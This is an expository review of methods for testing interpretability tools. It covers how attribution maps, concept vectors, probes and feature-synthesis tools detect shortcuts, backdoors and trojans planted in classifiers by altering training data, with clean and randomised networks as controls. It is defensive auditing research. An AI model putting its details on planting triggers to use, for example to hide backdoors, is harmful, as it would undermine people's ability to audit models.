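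The conclusion about TCAV has a different weakness. The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and assesses whether chance could explain it. They interpret the lack of a significant difference as high similarity, but the test can also miss a real difference when it has too little data. If each network contributed six scores, one for each part of the hand that served as a concept, the gap would have to reach five-sixths to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 scores from each, one for every time the researchers refitted a concept vector, it would still have to reach about 0.2. If the test pools scores from different concepts, it also doesn't account for which score belongs to which concept, so a network that relied on the wrist and another that relied on a finger joint could have identical distributions.

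To show that two sets of explanations are alike, testers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out a difference that large. Comparing clean networks with one another would help them choose that size.

### The study of 200 people

The user study avoids some of these problems because it measures what people decide. The researchers asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier on the five-point scale from their 2020 study. A higher rating means a stronger recommendation. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. One group knew the classifier might rely on a spurious cue, and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or predictions without an explanation. These are the median ratings.

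| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Planted model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Planted model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the planted model, with a median rating of 2. No other group's median fell below the middle of the scale, which supports the claim that people without a warning did not reliably reject a bad model.

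The explanations look better when the clean and planted models in the same table are compared. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the planted model one point lower than the clean one, while people without an explanation rated both the same. For TCAV, the gap was still one point after a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which put the clean model at the middle of the scale and the planted model below it. Greater suspicion could explain that shift, even if people got no better at telling the models apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a change in the gap.

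### Letting a classifier judge the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the study with a different test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replace the human user with a classifier that receives one explanation and decides whether it came from a model with a planted shortcut or a clean one. The score is the classifier's accuracy on models not used to train it, so guessing would score about 50%.

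They chose this score because of its connection to information theory. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, its average loss in bits would be

1 − D(planted explanations, clean explanations),

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal and their losses were hard to estimate, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

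For each cue, the researchers trained 100 planted and 100 clean networks from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. Unlike CCM, this design accounts for how much explanations vary among clean networks. If explanations differ between planted and clean networks only as much as they differ between clean networks, the classifier can only guess.

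The group first tried both approaches on invented explanations of known quality. The classifier reached 82% accuracy with ideal heatmaps, which correctly highlighted the cue or the shape, and 51% with heatmaps of pure noise. The older measures barely distinguished the ideal heatmaps from the noise.

| Invented heatmaps | Classifier's accuracy | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 82% | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
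| Pure noise | 51% | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Noise heatmaps had an SSIM of 0.996 here, while random images scored below 0.00023 in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the scale of the heatmap values. If the values are small enough, the two constants in the SSIM formula dominate and any two maps score close to 1. A score such as 0.5 can therefore mean different things in different studies, or even for different methods in the same study if their maps have different ranges.

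The main experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. The group tested integrated gradients, along with a method that finds influential training images and another that extracts concepts from activations. The figure in brackets in the table is the accuracy on the hardest images, which lacked the cue and belonged to classes that the cue did not mark.

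| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% (59%) | 89% (86%) | 72% (58%) |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% (69%) | 88% (83%) | 71% (60%) |
| dSprites, noise | 72% (61%) | 80% (71%) | 74% (65%) |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% (100%) | 68% (62%) | 60% (56%) |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% (100%) | 87% (84%) | 72% (64%) |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% (98%) | 70% (65%) | 57% (57%) |

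Explanations contained information about the shortcut even when the image did not show it. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a planted network almost perfectly from heatmaps in which a person would see nothing wrong. CCM for those heatmaps was 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high similarity on the scale from the 2022 study. A high CCM therefore means only that SSIM doesn't detect a warning, though the heatmaps may still contain one.

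This answers the practical question less well than it may seem to, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same cue, planted in the same way. An auditor who could train those networks would already know which shortcut to look for. A harder test would train the classifier on networks with the square and test it on networks with the stripe. If it still succeeded, explanations would contain some general sign of shortcuts.

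### Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, also compare suspect networks with clean ones, but without training a judge on examples of the fault. They took 12 clean ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each image, a suspect network's anomaly score is

(average distance from its explanation to the clean networks' explanations) / (average distance between two clean networks' explanations).

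Distances come from a separate image network, because distances measured this way match people's sense of visual similarity fairly well. A method detects a suspect if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than that of every clean network.

The researchers tested 24 suspect models. Ten had stark anomalies, such as training on very noisy images, and these anomalies usually also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Four had a planted shortcut, the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. Six had a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong answer. Three had never seen one of the classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. Besides attribution methods, the researchers tested caricatures, synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer responds to in a picture.

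| Suspects detected | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark anomaly (10) | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Printed class number (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Missing class (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four networks with the planted shortcut, even though the images used did not contain it. With a proper baseline, a heatmap can therefore sometimes indicate a cue that nobody has named. But the same method detected only one backdoor in six. Caricatures detected only one of the shortcut networks but every backdoor.

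These counts depend on which image network is used to measure distance. Guided backpropagation detected four backdoors with the original network, but one and five with the two alternatives. The researchers describe their results as robust to this choice, which is true of the broad contrast between stark and subtle anomalies but not of guided backpropagation's count. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the researchers used all 12 clean networks to set the threshold and had none left to test it. If a thirteenth clean network were as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, the rate would be 1 in 13, or about 8%.

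Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher on images where a suspect network behaved unusually. They used 40 ordinary images and 40 with the trigger or cue. For backdoors, every attribution method had an AUC of at least 0.94. For the printed number, Grad-CAM's AUC was close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.55. Integrated gradients reached 0.77 to 0.85 when some training images had the number, but only 0.42 when all of them did. A network trained only on images with a number may also behave unusually on ordinary images, making the two sets hard to separate.

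The researchers deliberately made the test easy. Real networks differ in much more than their seeds, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data, so a tool's failure on this test is stronger evidence than its success. An auditor would also need a dozen clean copies of the network, and someone who can train those might deploy one of them instead.

### Building an input that reveals the trigger

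Feature synthesis methods also don't need a data set that contains the cue, because they create the input. They start from noise or an image generator and search for a picture, or a patch to paste into a picture, that makes the network choose a given class.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested nine such methods on planted trojans, which are triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering its training data. Four were pasted patches, such as a smiley, four were styles that covered the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were natural objects, such as a fork that made the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the styles on 82% to 100%. The natural objects, which are the closest to real shortcuts, worked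 on only 31% to 43%.

The researchers showed the synthesised pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine together. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. No method worked for the styles. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods scored highest, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

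For comparison, the team ran 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch and checked how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, consistently beat a simple edge detector. An edge detector uses no information about the network, so there is little evidence that a method explains the network if it can't beat that baseline.

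The synthesis test is partly open-ended because it didn't give the methods the trigger. But it did give them the class that the trigger produced, and people only had to recognise the answer among eight options, whereas an auditor has neither advantage. The survey also didn't include a clean network. Some people might see an apple in pictures synthesised for "bucket" even if the network had no apple trojan, and only the same survey on a clean network would show how often that happens.

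A competition on the same network removed the multiple-choice options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports five teams' guesses about four secret natural triggers. The teams knew the target classes, such as "drum", and had to name the object that made the network predict each one.

| Entry | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (synthesised patches) | 4 of 4 |
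| TextCAVs (concept vectors made from words) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (synthesised patches, refined by an image generator) | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype generation (synthesised pictures of a class) | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE (natural patches that fool the network) | 1 of 4 |

The two entries that found all four both compared the suspect network with a clean one. TextCAVs turns a long list of words into concept vectors and ranks them by how much more the suspect responds to them than the clean network does. This removes most concepts that any good classifier would use. The entry also shows that concept methods can find a cue nobody suspected if they can test enough concepts with little compute, although the right word still has to be on the list. RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 trojans, but it still failed on the style trojans.

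### Using language models to name the cue

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to suggest what an unknown cue might be. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs experiments on an image classifier. The agent proposes an attribute the classifier might rely on, such as a classroom behind a teacher, then generates or edits pictures and records the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the attribute. If the scores for the two sets don't differ as predicted, it starts again, for up to ten rounds.

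The benchmark contains 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. The researchers built these models by combining an object detector with an attribute detector and lowering the object's score when the attribute was missing. Because the reliance is built in rather than trained, the right answer is known without confirming that the model learned the cue, but a cue that a network has learned may be far more entangled with its other features. The agent's conclusions improved over successive rounds and were better than those of agents without the self-check. However, every model in the benchmark has a planted reliance, so the results can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

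*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) combines feature synthesis with written reports. It searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures the classifier strongly assigns to a class. A language model then describes what the pictures have in common. The method requires no data, but the generator has its own associations. If it tends to draw waterbirds on water, water may appear in the report even if the classifier doesn't use it. Running the method on a clean classifier would show how often this happens.

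A classifier's mistakes can also point to an unnamed cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches for concepts that become more active when a missed case is corrected and less active when a false positive is corrected. This method recovered the known cue in coloured digits and in birds photographed on land or water, but only partly recovered gender in photographs of faces. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points on birds and 10.4 on faces, so the concepts did affect the networks' predictions. The method relies on errors, so it needs some test images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

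The most complete recent test is in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), which includes clean models as well as models with planted shortcuts. The researchers paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one network on clips with the accompanying sound and one on clips without it. Four of the five networks trained with the accompanying sound did significantly worse when it was missing, so the researchers counted those shortcuts as learned. The fifth, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did not, so they used it as a negative control.

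Their procedure finds the parts of a clip that most affect the output and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model reduces the descriptions of 30 clips to five concepts. A concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it. The procedure named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the dog network, or the accompanying sound for any of the five clean networks.

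With so few networks, detecting the shortcut in three out of four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and finding no false alarms in five clean networks is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. The clean networks were also an easy control. The clips explained for them seem to have come from the data without added laughter, and if so, the procedure had no laughter to report. Running the clean networks on clips with laughter would be a fairer test.

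The clean applause network also produced other odd concepts, including "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to language models that misidentified applause, and "beep" to music that was cut off abruptly. They also suggest that some unexpected concepts reveal real shortcuts in the data, but they did not test this by changing those sounds. An auditor who did not know about the planted laughter would have no reason to treat "beep", which four of the six models supported, differently from "laughter", which five supported. The clean network therefore gave no false alarm for the planted cue, but it may have given two by the standard of an open-ended search.

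## Randomised models and labels as negative controls

Using a clean model as a negative control takes a lot of work, because researchers have to train it and confirm that it doesn't use the cue. Erasing what a trained network has learned takes less work. If a tool gives much the same explanation before and after, it probably wasn't explaining anything the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for attribution methods based on this idea.

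### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The researchers started with the top layer, which is closest to the output, and worked down until they had reset every layer, making a new heatmap at each step. In a separate version, they reset only one layer and left the rest alone. They ran the test on Inception v3, a photograph classifier that they reset in 17 steps, and on several small networks for handwritten digits and clothing pictures.

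For the label test, the researchers trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared its heatmaps of test pictures with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | After resetting the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changes. | The map changes substantially. |
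| Grad-CAM | The map changes. | The map changes and becomes more broken up. |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change almost at once, but the object's outline stays visible. | The signs change, but the object's outline stays visible. |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes, whichever layers are reset. | The map changes somewhat, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence. |

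Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether testers keep the plus and minus signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Without signs, it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in one of the photographs. The unsigned maps stay similar because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Suppose that 80% of a picture is black, with a value of zero, and the rest is evenly bright. Multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients, half of them negative, gives two maps with a rank correlation of about zero if the signs are kept and about 0.98 if they are dropped. The high correlation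 comes entirely from the picture, because both maps are zero wherever it is black.

Even an untrained network can produce a convincing map of edges. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 if it wasn't. In a flat area all nine results have the same sign, so the gradient is either zero or the sum of all the weights. Near an edge some results are positive and others are not, so the gradient takes other values and the edge stands out. This happens with random weights too.

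A method that fails the weight-randomisation test ignores the weights, so it can't help anyone debug a network. If it fails the label-randomisation test, it can't explain how the pictures relate to their labels, because it ignores those labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with random diagnoses. If a heatmap looks the same for a network trained on those diagnoses as for one trained on the correct ones, it doesn't explain the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

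But neither randomised network is a clean model. A network with random weights still computes its output from the pixels, so pasting a hospital tag onto a radiograph will usually change that output. A network that memorised shuffled labels may use the tag as one of many details to recognise individual pictures. A map that gives the tag some credit could therefore be correct for both networks. The tests measure only whether the map changes.

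### When both maps should look the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map may stay the same when a network is randomised because of the pictures rather than the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights it, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. Two similar maps could then both be right. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train Inception v3, because its pictures usually show one centred object.

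In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the testers use. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ P(t | x) · [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)], summed over the tasks t,

where S(x; M) is the heatmap of picture x for network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case in which all the tasks are natural ones.

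They then built tasks for which a trained and a random network should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label, and the trained network was correct about 77% of the time. In the published examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and the random networks' maps looked clearly different.

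This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. Denain and Steinhardt's results also count against that claim, because guided backpropagation detected nine of their ten stark anomalies from ordinary photographs. But the only evidence that it is accurate is a few example maps, and Yang and Kim found that it kept highlighting a pasted dog after the dog had become useless. A narrower version of the 2018 finding also still holds, because a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. That is a serious problem for someone who has only that map.

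### Noise and half-reset networks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight test to rank methods. They compared it with a test that blurs the 30 patches a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Over 1,000 photographs and three architectures, guided backpropagation did much better on the blurring test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three on the weight test. The same was true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

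One reason is that noisy maps do well on the weight test. The test often compares two maps with SSIM, which is close to zero when both maps vary a lot but their covariance is near zero, as with two unrelated noise maps. For example, if the covariance in a window is zero, both variances are 0.05, and the constant B in the SSIM formula is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, then the factor that contains the covariance is about 0.009. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers for every map would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on the test. Testers could estimate how much by also measuring how far each map changes when it should hardly change, for example after adding faint noise to the picture.

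Resetting from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so a correct map should assign it no importance before or after the reset. Regions with strong activations will also usually dominate both maps. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive a formula showing that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

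Networks with residual connections are an extreme case, because much of the signal bypasses the reset layer. Resetting one late layer of a ResNet-34 barely changed the LRP map, but the scores for the 1,000 classes also remained strongly related to the original ones, so a completely different map would have been wrong.

The comparison with the blurring test is less convincing than these arguments, because the ranking from such a test depends on how testers remove the pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements for the removed pixels and got very different orders. The problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so gradient times input gives the right order for this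 test. Adding a small amount to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same amount to x₂, so the plain gradient gives the right order for that test. Binder and colleagues used only blurring, and they acknowledge that other changes would give other measurements.

### Revised versions of the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes Smooth MPRT, a version of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) that averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, and resets the network from the bottom up. As expected, gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed some of their noise, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so averaging removed only about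 a tenth of the gap. Noise biases the original test, but on this evidence it doesn't explain most of the difference between methods, unless a lot of noise remained after averaging.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It resets the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained.

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. Suppose a trained network's map has 70% of its values in one bin and 10% in each of three others, while the random network's map has 25% in each. The entropies are 0.94 and 1.39, so the score q is about 0.47. A positive score counts in the method's favour, on the assumption that an explanation of a random network should contain less information.

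Efficient MPRT solves the problem that noise can be mistaken for success in a pairwise comparison, but its histogram does not record where the values are in the map. If a reset moved all of a map's credit from the hospital tag to an equally large area of bone, its score q would be zero. Efficient MPRT is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a method can locate a shortcut.

The choice of which layers to reset still matters in recent work. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains how far apart a network places two inputs. When the researchers reset layers one at a time, the correlation with the original map was 0.10 or 0.11 for three of the four layers and 0.92 for the other. When they reset layers cumulatively, in either direction, no correlation exceeded 0.30. A tester who reset only the layer with the 0.92 correlation might have rejected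 a method that every other version of the test supported.

None of the critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Yona and Greenfeld argue that it is necessary only where the correct explanations differ. Binder and colleagues would keep the similarity score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the explanation, but would not use it to choose between two methods that pass. Together, the objections favour resetting the whole network, keeping the signs, confirming that the output has changed, and using pictures in which a trained network should use only part of what is visible.

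### The dead salmon

Other tools can also produce findings on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

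The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT network given random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. At each layer, they extracted the main directions in which the activations varied and correlated each with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

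These two findings have different causes. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it. But a correction won't necessarily remove the probe's success, because the network's vectors may contain the information the probe needs. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment.

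### A test against random networks

The paper's remedy is to compare a finding with what the same analysis produces on many randomised networks. Researchers choose a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network. They then randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

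Adding one to the top and bottom counts the trained network as one of the group. If training had made no difference to T, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of p being 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. This holds for any B, but p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. With 20, p is 0.05 or less only if the trained network beats all of them, because a single tie or loss raises p to 0.095.

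Testing several layers raises the problem of multiple comparisons. When 12 layers are tested at an overall level of 5%, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0042 for a layer to count as significant, which takes at least 239 randomised networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each randomised network takes only 20, because it is a single test.

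The paper states that no dead-salmon results can remain if randomisation resets all the weights. This is too strong, because a test at the 5% level will still give a significant result for up to one in 20 random networks.

The choice of T is also harder for attribution methods than for probes. The paper suggests, as one option, the correlation between a method's scores and the measured effects of changing the input. But a random network's output also depends on its input, so a perfect attribution method would have a high correlation on both trained and random networks, and the test would find no difference between them. To learn whether training caused a finding, researchers need a statistic that describes the finding itself, such as the share of attribution that falls on the tag.

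### How much of a probe's success remains

An appendix to the paper applies the test to three probes, each with 100 randomised networks.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers are much better. | No layer is significantly better. |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All layers are better. | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and by much less. |
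| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, a small language model | All layers are much better. | The final layers are significantly better. |

The sentiment result shows that probe accuracy, even far above chance, is not evidence that a network has learned anything. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probe's advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a probe on averaged activations may be a poor way to detect what the network has learned.

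For the place names, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered that to about 38% by the last layer. The trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. The standard deviation here measures how much randomised networks differ from one another, which can be very little, so even a small improvement can be many standard deviations. The paper describes this one as slight. The trained layers almost certainly add something, but much of the geographical information was already in the word vectors.

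### Choosing what to randomise

A network with every weight reset is the easiest baseline for a trained network to outperform. The paper lists milder controls, which leave more of the network intact and so test narrower questions. Several require no training, so they take no more compute than running the network once.

| What researchers change | What stays the same | What a difference from the trained network shows |
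|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed to the finding. |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the network | The finding depends on what that block learned. |
| The directions in activation space, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular directions, such as single units. |
| The stage of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed to the finding. |
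| The labels given to a probe | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the label. |

A randomisation that doesn't suit the tool can make the test meaningless. If researchers rotate a layer's activations and then train a new linear probe on them, training can rotate the probe's weights to match, and the probe will be exactly as accurate as before. Every rotated network would tie with the trained one, so p would be 1 whatever the network had learned. Rotation is more useful for checking a claim that a particular unit represents the tag. Shuffling only the probe's labels makes the test too easy to pass, because a probe on an untrained network could pass it too.

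### Why failing is more informative than passing

If a tool gives the same output on a trained and a random network when the right answers differ, its output doesn't reflect what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that the tool works, because a random network differs from a trained one in nearly everything. A tool can detect that large difference and miss the small one between a planted and a clean model. Grad-CAM passed both tests in 2018, but it detected only one of Denain and Steinhardt's four networks with a printed class number. Plain gradients also passed, yet in the 2022 experiment on dog photographs, their maps matched the tag slightly better on clean networks than on planted ones.

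A false alarm can pass the Monte Carlo test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a tag covers 1% of a radiograph and that a tool puts at most 3% of its attribution there on each of 20 random networks. The tool puts 30% there on a planted network and 12% on a clean one. The tag hardly affects the clean network's output, but the network has learned to detect sharp shapes, and the tool highlights whatever activates those detectors. Both percentages exceed those of all 20 random networks, so both have a p-value of 0.048. The test correctly shows that training affected the map in each case, but only a comparison with other clean networks would show that 12% is normal for a network that doesn't rely on the tag. Random networks lack the learned detectors that caused the false alarm, so they don't meet epidemiology's requirement of a shared bias structure.

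A planted model can, however, make the randomisation tests fairer. If the planted network relies mainly on the tag, a correct map of a tagged radiograph should concentrate on the tag, while a correct map for a fully reset copy of the network will usually be more spread out. This answers Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because the two maps should differ and testers know in advance where the trained network's map should concentrate.

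## Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe can produce false alarms in a way that most attribution methods can't, because the probe is a trained classifier. If a probe reads each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy, the model may have computed the parts of speech. But the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned that "dog" is a noun. Comparison with a randomised network doesn't fully separate these explanations, because even the randomised BERT's activations still identified the words it had received.

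### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They leave the model alone and give the probe a second, meaningless task. Each distinct word receives a random label from the 45 parts of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The model had no reason to learn these labels. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

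selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Several probes were tested on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The linear probe has no hidden layers, and the deeper probes have one or two.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
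| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The large hidden layers added 0.1 percentage points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so they mostly helped the probe memorise. Reducing the layers to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help the deeper probes on this task.

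The simplest probe isn't always the best choice, though. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity alone isn't enough to tell whether the larger probe's extra accuracy on the real task comes from memorising or from grammatical information that a simpler probe can't extract.

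Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech had almost the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity and must therefore use something that the model computed. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nearly all of the gap in selectivity arises because the probe did about 10 points worse on the control task when it used the second layer. This shows that words are harder to identify from that layer, but it doesn't show that parts of speech are easier to read.

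*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its method, which uses prompts to probe a model, scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points less than on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but a different test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on the control task's random labels depends only on the probe. It also depends on the model, because the probe has to identify each word from the model's activations.

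A control task also has to include the shortcut that testers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two more recent language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only thing about a state that can help predict its label. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Giving each word a random label would not have tested for this shortcut, because the suspected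 cue was the position and not the word.

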